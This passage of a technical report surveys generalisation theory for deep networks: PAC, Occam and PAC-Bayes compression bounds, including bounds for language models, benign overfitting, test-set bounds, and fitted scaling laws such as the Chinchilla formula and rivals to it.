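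In a follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that sufficiently stable learners have tight bounds. A learner is stable if the loss of its learned rule hardly changes when some training examples are left out. Learners whose preferences make them unstable do not have tight bounds. The parity learner is unstable because one more training example can move it to a rule that disagrees with its previous one on half of all inputs. One of the theorems ruling out tight bounds applies to any class of large VC dimension d, but only up to √d/10 examples. For the CIFAR-10 network, with d of about 100 million, that is about 1,000 images, so the theorem does not cover the full training set.

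A less demanding test is whether a measure moves with the error. In *Position*, a paper on the fragility of such measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the image network ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing, in three settings that differed only in the optimiser or its learning rate. They tracked the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another standard optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three settings.

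Another measure, from the PAC-Bayes family, was less sensitive to the optimiser, but its values were almost the same for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's error differs widely across these datasets. Zhang and Louis recommend that people who propose a measure check it for such failures. Their results support the view that a property of the final weights, without information about the training procedure and the data, is a poor explanation of why a network works.

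### "Not learnable" and "will not generalise"

None of these results implies that a large network will do badly. If a class is not PAC learnable, no sample size is enough for every distribution, but a network trained with a particular rule may still generalise on a particular distribution.

A class can be PAC learnable even when a particular network from it has a high true error. Any fixed ReLU architecture has a finite VC dimension, so the class of rules it can represent is PAC learnable, though only from billions of examples. A network with that architecture that has fitted 50,000 random labels still has a true error of 90%. A learner can also succeed when the class is not PAC learnable, as when a simple filter learns the spam addresses within one mail domain.

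People also confuse both claims with a third, that the sample is too small for the class. If a class can label 100,000 images in every possible way, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every training procedure fails on some labelling when it gets only 50,000 of them. Random labels are hard in this way, but labels that describe what is in a photograph evidently are not, since the small Inception network gets 85.8% of its test images right. With 10,000 test images, that figure is accurate to about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many parameters the network has, provided nobody used the test images to choose the network.

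A vacuous bound therefore gives no information about how well a network performs. Zhao (2026) similarly writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that such bounds may be valid but numerically loose. They can't provide a reason to expect a low error before the test, because that requires an assumption about D.

### Benign overfitting

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler, 2020) shows how much an assumption about the data distribution can help. It studies least squares with more features than examples, where the learner uses the smallest weights that fit every label exactly, including the noise. Its theorem identifies the distributions for which this does almost no harm to the learner's predictions.

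Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples. Ten strong features each have a variance of 1 and determine the label, apart from noise of variance σ². A million weak features each have a variance of one millionth and are unrelated to the label. The model has 1,000,010 weights, far more than the number of examples, so distribution-free bounds give no useful guarantee.

Any two examples have almost unrelated weak features, so the learner can use them to adjust its prediction for one training example without affecting the others. On the strong features, the learner behaves like ridge regression with a penalty equal to the total variance of the weak features, which is 1. This penalty is tiny compared with the 1,000 examples, so the learner finds the strong weights almost exactly. It uses the weak features to fit whatever the strong ones can't explain, which is mostly noise. A new example has different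 weak features, so its prediction picks up very little of that noise.

Up to constant factors, the excess error due to noise is

σ²(k/n + n/R),

where k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones. R is the square of the sum of the weak variances divided by the sum of their squares, which is a million here. The excess is therefore about σ²(0.01 + 0.001). Ordinary least squares on the ten strong features alone would have an excess of about 0.01σ², so fitting all the noise costs only about a tenth more.

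The same learner does badly if the variances change. With only 1,100 weak features and the same total variance, the noise is spread over too few features, and the excess rises to about 10σ², as it does near the peak of the least-squares learning curve. With a million weak features of variance 0.001 each, the implicit penalty grows to 1,000 and halves the strong weights, which loses a quarter of the signal. If all million features had equal variance and shared the signal equally, the learner would recover only about 0.1% of the signal from 1,000 examples. Fitting noise is benign only when a few directions carry the signal and the noise is spread over very many weak ones.

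These conditions mainly concern the features, not the labels, so a designer could partly check them without labelling anything. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) suggests building such assumptions about the distribution into generalisation bounds, for instance by using unlabelled data. But a designer can't tell from unlabelled data whether the label depends on the strong features.

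### A theory with evolving kernels

Benign overfitting is a result about linear models. The neural tangent kernel is one way to connect it to neural networks. For each pair of examples, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In extremely wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In ordinary networks, it changes a lot because the network learns its own features.

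Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the kernel as it changes. They take the network's outputs on the training set together and divide the possible changes to them into two groups. The signal channel contains the directions in which training reduced the loss, and the reservoir contains the rest. Training can change an output only by changing the weights, and test predictions depend on the same weights. A direction that never produced a change in the weights therefore can't have affected any test prediction, so label noise that remains in the reservoir is harmless.

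Noise in the signal channel can hurt test performance, but Litman and Guo argue that training in small batches limits the damage. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. The random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time. For the squared loss, they also prove that the changes in the training outputs exactly determine the changes in the test outputs, however much the kernel changes. In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and the predicted changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones.

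The theory led to a modified optimiser that updates a weight only when the batch's average gradient for it is large compared with how much that gradient varies between examples. On a small arithmetic task, a transformer trained with this optimiser reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. This supports the idea that agreement between examples matters, as in Chatterjee and Zielinski's six-weight model, but faster training on one task is not strong evidence for the whole theory.

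The explanation of overfitting is incomplete. A network that has fitted all its noisy labels has moved in every direction, so it has no reservoir left in the strict sense. For such a network, the explanation has to rely on directions that training changed but that barely affect test predictions, like the weak features in the linear example. The number of these directions depends on the data.

The results also depend on other assumptions. The proofs require outputs that vary smoothly with the weights, which strictly excludes ReLU networks. The limit on noise holds only if replacing two training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by at most order 1/n. Litman and Guo assume this stability, which is close to the property that Gastpar and colleagues found sufficient for a tight bound. The theory describes a training run that has already taken place, so a designer can't use it to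 predict how many examples will be enough.

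## Bounds that give usable numbers for large models

The random-label experiment rules out any useful error bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples. A bound can still be useful if it also depends on the rule that training returns. The simplest such bound comes from one change to the proof for finite classes, and theorists have applied it to networks with billions of weights.

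### A weight for every rule

The proof for finite classes divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among the rules, but an unequal division works just as well. Before seeing any data, the designer gives each rule h a weight P(h), its prior, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. H may even be infinite, as long as the designer can list its rules one after another. The bound then takes three steps:

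1. For one fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t to e^(−2nt²).
2. The designer allows rule h a failure probability of δ·P(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·P(h) and solving for t gives the rule its own margin.
3. By the union bound, the probability that any rule exceeds its margin is at most the sum of δ·P(h) over all rules, which is at most δ.

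So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Theorists call this the Occam bound because designers usually give simpler rules larger weights. In the ten-question spam filter, we could give equal shares of the weight to each possible number of requirements, from zero to ten, and to the rule that flags nothing, then divide each share equally among its rules. With 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05, a conjunction with two requirements gets a margin of 7.3 percentage points, and one with seven gets 8.7. Equal weights for all rules would give every conjunction 8.4. The weights have a fixed total, so a smaller margin for some rules means a larger one for others.

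The bound is still distribution-free, since it holds for every D and has no term that depends on D. But the designer no longer knows in advance how many examples will be enough, because the margin depends on which rule the learner returns. H can contain every rule that a computer program can compute, a class of infinite VC dimension. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because on a hard distribution the learner either keeps a high training error or returns a rule with a tiny weight, and in both cases the bound is too high to be useful.

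### File size as a measure of complexity

Any way of storing rules as files supplies a set of weights. If each rule has its own string of bits and no string is the beginning of another, then Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, implies that the sum of 2^(−b) over all the strings is at most 1, where b is the length of a string. The designer can therefore give a rule of b bits the weight P(h) = 2^(−b), so that ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.693b. An ordinary file of C bits needs only about 2·log₂C extra bits to ensure that no file is the beginning of another.

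Take the network with three hidden layers that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Storing its 1,735,178 weights at 32 bits each takes 55.5 million bits, and the margin is about 1,960 percentage points. If someone could compress the network to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the margin would be

√((0.693 × 8,000 + 3.0)/100,000) = 23.6 points.

With a training error of 2%, the true error would be at most 25.6% at 95% confidence. To bring that bound within five percentage points of the training error, the file would have to be about 360 bits.

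Random labels are almost always incompressible, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them from ten categories needs a file of at least about 166,000 bits. Its margin is then about 107 points. The same architecture can have a useful limit after training on true labels and a vacuous one after training on random labels. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a measure of generalisation must distinguish true labels from random ones, and Wilson argues that the Occam bound therefore passes this test.

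The limit holds however the network is trained, and the formula uses the network's training error and file size. The designer has to fix the file format before seeing the data, or else add the bits needed to specify the choice to the file size. Picking the best of 1,000 compression settings, for example, adds about ten bits. Compression usually changes a network's predictions, so the training error has to be measured on the compressed network, and the limit applies to that network and not to the original.

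For some classifiers, no choice of prior would help. By Hoeffding's inequality, nearly the same margin also limits how far the training error can exceed the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-reversal argument applies to any such two-sided limit, so for their linear classifier the margin must be close to 100 percentage points, whatever the prior.

### A distribution over rules

Many slightly different settings of a network's weights usually work equally well, and specifying one of them exactly wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this waste. The designer fixes a prior distribution P over the weights before seeing the data. After training, they choose a second distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible Q satisfies

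average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values that are equally likely under P. Specifying one value takes ten bits. If 256 of the values work equally well and Q is uniform over them, the divergence of Q from P is ln 4 nats, or two bits. This saves eight bits per weight, or eight million bits for a million such weights. But the bound then applies to a stochastic network, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction.

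PAC-Bayes bounds can depend on details that don't affect predictions. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output the same but can change the divergence. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, searched for the rescaling with the lowest divergence. This typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, which was enough to bring some vacuous bounds below 100%.

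### Limits for image classifiers

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy took the first step for modern networks by choosing Q to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2017 error bound as about 17% on MNIST digits, for a stochastic network with a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reached a bound of about 2.3% for a stochastic network with a test error of 1.4%.

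Tight bounds are harder to get for photographs. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks by training only a small number of free parameters and rounding them. Wilson cites their upper bound on the error for CIFAR-10 as 16.6%, whereas Göring and colleagues list 58.2% for the same work. The lower figure comes from using part of the training set to choose the prior and computing the bound on the rest. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used in the bound. It also makes the method resemble an ordinary test on held-out data.

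### Limits for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. The usual solution is to mix a little uniform guessing into every prediction, which caps the loss. Tokens in a document also depend on each other, so they are not i.i.d. examples.

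In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent examples. They used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but trained only a short list of numbers. Fixed random matrices turned this list into changes to the network's weights. A random seed regenerates the matrices and the starting weights, so a file describing the trained network has to store little more than the list.

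For the version with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing at random among all the tokens. The bound guarantees that the model gives the right token a probability of at least about 1 in 4,500 on average, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The compressed model actually scored 10.53 bits on held-out text, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20, but its bound was 70.76, which is useless because it is worse than random guessing.

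Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents as examples. Given the text so far, the loss on the next token differs from its expected value by an amount that averages zero, even though the tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality limits sums of such differences much as Hoeffding's does for independent ones. The sample size for Amber, the larger of their two datasets, is then 1.2 trillion. With so many examples, the bound can stay small even when the file is long, so they could take released models such as Meta's LLaMA2 and only round the weights.

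| Model | Weights | Examples counted | Limit, bits per token | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, compressed during training | 124 million | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Larger GPT-2, compressed during training | 849 million | documents | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, rounded after training | 124 million | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, rounded after training | 774 million | tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
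| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 13 billion | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2 bits per weight | 70 billion | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token-level bounds get worse as the models grow, although larger models predict text better. At two bits per weight, the square root in the formula is about 0.06 for the LLaMA2 model with 7 billion weights and 0.20 for the one with 70 billion. The margin is this square root multiplied by the range of the loss. If the range is about 15 bits, the margin rises from roughly one bit to three, which outweighs the reduction in training loss.

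The token limits also cover less than the risk does. They limit the expected loss if the next token were redrawn after passages already in the training text, so they don't cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most passages have many plausible continuations, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the ones it saw. They also checked that the limits reflect more than simple word statistics. A table of how often each token follows the previous one had a limit of 10.5 bits, and tables with longer contexts had higher limits. GPT-2 had a limit of 7.9 bits when it could see only the previous four tokens.

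*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) improves the bound for developers who enlarge the model and its training text together, at about one weight per 20 tokens. Let C be the model's file size in natural-log units divided by the number of tokens. The paper replaces the main term of the earlier token bound, which was proportional to √C, with one proportional to C, plus a √C term that is small when the loss varies little from token to token. For three-bit weights, C is about 0.10 and √C about 0.32. In the paper's worked example, the limit on the loss is about 2.6 bits above a training loss of about 2.9 bits. This limit again applies to redrawn tokens and a rounded, smoothed version of the model.

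The limit computed for Pythia, a family of public models with public training text, fell as the models grew. Most of the margin stayed the same because it depends on the ratio of weights to tokens. The limit fell because larger models had a lower training loss, their loss varied less across tokens, and rounding harmed them less.

### An October 2026 certificate that does not hold

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, reports much lower bounds for uncompressed networks. For three convolutional networks on MNIST, the largest with 4.2 million weights, the error bounds are 8.8% to 9.4%, while the test errors are 0.8% to 1.0%.

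The method places the prior on data distributions instead of weights. Training turns a data distribution into a network, so the divergence between the two resulting distributions over networks can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions over data. That step is correct, but Vashishtha then computes the divergence over data after sorting the inputs into 256 cells. Sorting can't increase a divergence, so this gives a lower limit on the full divergence, while the proof needs an upper limit. With the uniform base distribution in the experiments, the full divergence is infinite, because the prior gives zero probability to the exact training examples and the distribution compared with it gives them positive probability.

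The reported numbers have the same problem. The margin is 8.70 points for all six networks, from a linear classifier to the largest convolutional one, and the cell counts do not depend on the labels. A network that had memorised random labels would therefore also get a limit of about 8.7%, although its true error would be 90%. So these figures are not evidence that the limit is valid for such networks.

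### Ten thousand fresh examples

Testing the finished network on fresh examples gives a much simpler guarantee. This test-set bound is the Occam bound for a class with a single rule. The network is fixed before the test examples are drawn, so its weight is 1 and ln(1/P(h)) is zero. With 10,000 test examples, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points for a model of any size.

For low error rates, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If a network makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 test images, its true error is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. This works without modifying the network. If a team compares 1,000 finished networks on the same images, each network gets 1/1,000 of the 5% failure probability, and the Hoeffding margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

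The test examples can't also be used for training, which matters when labels are scarce. A mail provider with 2,000 labelled messages that sets aside 500 gets a margin of 6.1 points and trains on a quarter less data. A developer with a trillion tokens loses almost nothing by holding some back. The examples must also be unseen, and the web text used to train a language model may already contain its test questions. For the ordinary GPT-2 network, held-out text gives a loss of 4.35 bits, while the compression bound gives 70.76.

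Göring and colleagues build on the held-out approach by training five extra networks, each without a different fifth of the training data. They then add up three measured quantities: the error of a nearest-neighbour rule that compares images by an extra network's last hidden layer, how often that rule disagrees with the extra network, and how often the extra network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. After allowances for sampling error, the upper bound on the unmodified network's error is 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%.

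Counting the extra network's mistakes on its held-out fifth would give a tighter limit than the sum of the first two quantities. The three-part sum is more useful for diagnosis. As Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour error fell steadily, and only the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour rule and the network peaked. This suggests that the double-descent peak arises in the network's final layer, which turns the hidden features into a label.

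### Soft preferences instead of strict limits

If testing on fresh examples gives better numbers, compression bounds are mainly useful for explaining why a network works. Wilson makes the strongest case for using them this way. He argues that overparameterisation, benign overfitting and double descent don't require a new theory, because a long-established textbook bound already accounts for them. This fits his advice to prefer simple rules without excluding complicated ones.

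He cites networks that are biased toward rotational symmetry but not restricted to it. These networks did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in when tested on molecules, whose properties don't change when they rotate. They did much better on data with only approximate symmetry, because they could depart from it.

It is harder to explain why extra weights should strengthen the preference for simplicity. Wilson reports that larger networks, once trained, often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do. His explanation is that simple solutions tend to be flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In a larger network, these flat regions take up a much larger share of the settings that fit the data. Training would then tend to find a simple solution by default.

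This differs from the account of Chatterjee and Zielinski, in which gradient descent favours patterns that many examples share. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit its training set. These networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. If these results hold, the preference comes mainly from the architecture and not from the training method. He agrees that it is still unknown why larger networks are easier to compress.

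I think Wilson is right that good performance by a huge network doesn't conflict with classical theory. The bounds show that a short description and a low training error are enough for a low true error, but not that ordinary networks succeed for this reason. The original GPT-2 predicts far better than its compressed version, yet has no useful bound on its error. The bounds also leave open why training finds compressible networks on real data, because we measure the description length after training.

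### What more data does to the limit

A certificate applies to one trained network. If the provider buys more data and trains again, it gets a new network with a new training error and a new file size, and the old certificate covers neither. Let b be the file size after training on n examples. The limit is then

training error + √((0.693·b + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A larger n lowers this limit only if the training error and b don't grow too much. The table starts from the compressed network of 8,000 bits and quadruples n twice, with δ = 0.05.

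| What happens as the data grow | 50,000 examples | 200,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File stays at 8,000 bits, training error stays at 2% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| File grows as √n, training error stays at 2% | 25.6% | 18.7% | 13.8% |
| File grows in proportion to n, training error stays at 2% | 25.6% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| File stays at 8,000 bits, training error rises to 10%, then 20% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 25.9% |

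The third row describes a network that memorises a fixed share of its examples, such as the wrongly labelled ones. Each new memorised example adds bits, so the limit never improves. In the last row, the file is too small to hold what the larger dataset requires, and the network makes more mistakes in training. Even in the first row, where the limit must fall, the true error can still rise beneath it.

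Forecasting the effect of more data therefore requires an assumption about how fast the file grows. Finzi and colleagues estimate this growth from the training run. Suppose a sender transmits the training text to a receiver, and both train identical copies of the model on each token as it arrives. The sender encodes every token with the current model, so early tokens take more bits than they would with the finished model. The total number of extra bits is an upper estimate of the information that has passed from the text into the weights.

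For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, as in the second row of the table. At the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested, it gives a looser limit than counting bits per weight, but they expect it to become tighter at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The extrapolation assumes that the loss keeps falling with data along the same smooth curve, which they take from measurements of earlier models, not from theory.

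## Scaling laws as a measured link between data and performance

Developers of language models use scaling laws, not PAC bounds, to decide how much text to train on. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the measured losses of many small models. Developers use it to predict the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once. It predicts the loss itself rather than an upper limit on it, but no proof guarantees that the prediction is right.

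### The compute-optimal formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data for the lowest loss. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model's size halves the number of training tokens. (In this section, D is the number of tokens, not the distribution they come from.)

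The loss is the same average per token as in the bounds for language models, but with natural logarithms instead of bits. Most of the text is new to the model when it arrives, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on fresh text. The formula they fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues took this shape from the usual way of splitting up the risk in learning theory. The theory they cite suggested exponents of about 1/2 for two-layer networks and for the slowest stage of training. The measured exponents were lower:

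L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion parameters and, for comparison, to one with 280 billion.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.91 |
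| 70 billion | unlimited | 0.083 | 0 | 1.77 |

Doubling the training text from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.03. This raises the typical probability of the right token only from 14.4% to 14.8%, but the gains multiply across tokens, so the model's probability for a 100-token passage rises about 18-fold. Halving the data term in the predicted loss takes about 12 times as much text, while halving a typical PAC bound takes four times as much data.

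The row with 280 billion parameters and the row with 1.4 trillion tokens need roughly the same amount of computing, and they correspond to DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their prediction that a smaller model with more text would be better, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the public data behind the formula stop at 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, so Chinchilla was an extrapolation to more than four times the range in both parameters and tokens. The row with 2.8 trillion tokens extends to almost nine times the largest token count in those data.

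### Later fits and rival formulas

DeepMind never released its raw measurements, so other researchers read 245 of them off the published plots. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published constants fit these points poorly and that a new fit differs substantially. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also fitted the formula to these points, and its results imply nearly equal exponents of about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. This agrees better with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. All three methods support increasing model size and text at roughly the same rate, but their estimates differ more the further they are extrapolated. For a model with one billion parameters, two of the methods give optimal amounts of 20 and 27 billion tokens. For one trillion parameters, they give 27 and 94 trillion.

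The constants also depend on the kind of text:

| Fit | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Factor of extra text that halves the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, mixed text | 0.34 | 0.28 | 12 |
| New fit to the same measurements | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Program code | 0.49 | 0.30 | 10 |

The C4 constants come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), and the code constants come from 117 training runs in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025). The estimated floor E is 1.87 for C4 and 0.22 for code, which is much more predictable than prose.

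*Scaling Laws for Code* also fitted a newer formula, Farseer, to the same runs. Farseer's average error was 0.82%, against 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula. The two fit almost equally well within the measured range, but Farseer has no floor, so it predicts that the loss can fall to zero. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of code, Farseer predicts a loss of about 0.20 and the Chinchilla formula predicts 0.24. There isn't yet enough data to tell which is right.

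*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines the separate exponents of the Chinchilla formula with a link between model size and data. When fitted to a full grid of training runs, the new formula had roughly half the Chinchilla formula's error on moderate extrapolations and nearly the same error on the furthest ones. When the fit used an L-shaped subset of the runs, the Chinchilla formula's error on the furthest extrapolations was about six times the new formula's.

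The choice of runs can matter more than the formula. Suppose a developer trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter. Both terms of the formula are then powers of N alone, so the fit can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of more text. It may predict the next model in the series well but be useless for predicting the effect of doubling the text for the same model. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, on Wikipedia text, the fitted constant A was 4.26 million for runs in which size and data grew together and 239 for runs that varied the ratio.

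A common shortcut has a similar weakness. For each computing budget, researchers plot loss against model size, fit a parabola on a logarithmic scale and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows that this biases the estimates systematically, because a parabola is symmetric while the true curve is lopsided whenever α and β differ.

### Why a scaling law is not a theorem

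Unlike a PAC guarantee, a scaling law summarises runs with one data source, one training recipe and one range of sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues did test two other sources, C4 and GitHub code, and found nearly the same best split of compute between model size and training data. The loss itself depends on the source, as the different loss floors show.

Small changes in how models are trained can change the recommendation drawn from a scaling law. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended making both about 3.2 times larger. They trace much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step and which developers usually reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the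 same learning rate schedule for every run, so the shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down. This made small amounts of text look less useful than they are.

The power law fits only within a limited range. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) excluded the ten of its 245 points with the least text because they did not yet follow the law. At the other end, Hoffmann and colleagues saw that the best achievable loss bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic plot as models grow, but they left this curvature out of the formula.

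The most important difference for this report is that, with positive B and β, the term B/D^β shrinks with every additional token, whatever the measurements look like. If the true loss had a small peak, the fitted curve would pass through it and the rise would look like noise. A good fit is evidence that there were no large rises within the measured range, but it doesn't show that none will occur outside it. The formula assumes monotonicity, a property that many standard learners provably lack.

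The assumption fails when a model trains on repeated text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model for 100 passes over a dataset 40 times smaller than the Chinchilla formula recommends. The loss on held-out text reached its lowest value, 4.015, after 16 passes and then rose until the end of training. This curve tracks loss over training time rather than over new examples, but D in the formula counts the tokens a model processes, so a developer who counted repeated tokens as new ones would have predicted a steady fall.

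### Theories of the exponents

Finzi and colleagues assume compute-optimal training in their error bounds for language models, and they write that the reasons for the power law are not yet well understood. Researchers have proposed several theories to derive the power law from the statistics of the data.

The simplest explanation of the power law is about rare cases. Suppose a learner must meet each kind of situation once to master it, and the kth most common kind occurs with probability proportional to 1/k^(1+b). Then the probability that a new situation is of a kind the learner hasn't mastered falls as a power of the sample size, with exponent b/(1+b). For b = 1 the exponent is 1/2. An exponent of 0.28, as in the Chinchilla formula, needs b of about 0.39. If all kinds are equally common, the error falls exponentially instead. Novikov derives these results and shows that a mixture of training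 speeds inside a network, or a mixture of fast and slow learners, produces the same power law. The shape of a learning curve therefore doesn't reveal what caused it. The rare-case model leaves out generalisation, so it can't fully explain language models.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from known regularities of language. A few words are very common and most are rare, so the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. If the total information in the text grows in a similar way, and a model has limited data, parameters and computing power, then the model's loss follows a power law. The paper states the assumption behind each step but does not explain why the information in natural language should grow this way.

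Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict the exponent from two measurements of the text. The argument has three steps:

1. Words that are further apart are less strongly related. In TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−0.88). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of size about 1/√P, so a model can detect only relationships stronger than that. The furthest distance it can use therefore grows as P^(1/1.76).
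2. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−0.325).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the excess loss depends only on that reach. It then falls as P^(−0.325/1.76), or P^(−0.185).

With twice the text, the model can use context about 48% further back, and its excess loss falls by about 12%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained on both collections produced curves consistent with the predictions.

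Step 3 is the main assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks, and their evidence that it holds for transformers comes from measurements at short distances. Their largest datasets let a model use a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and read more than 100,000 at a time. The theory covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and it predicts how fast the loss falls but not its level.

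### Better base models that become worse after fine-tuning

A scaling law describes a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They also often train a small model on much more text than the compute-optimal amount, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla formula. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that such ratios are a good use of computing power if it must also cover sampling several answers to each question.

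Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether the extra text still helps after instruction tuning. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. The base model's performance on every task they measured improved up to the full 3 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned several saved copies on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, using the best learning rate for each.

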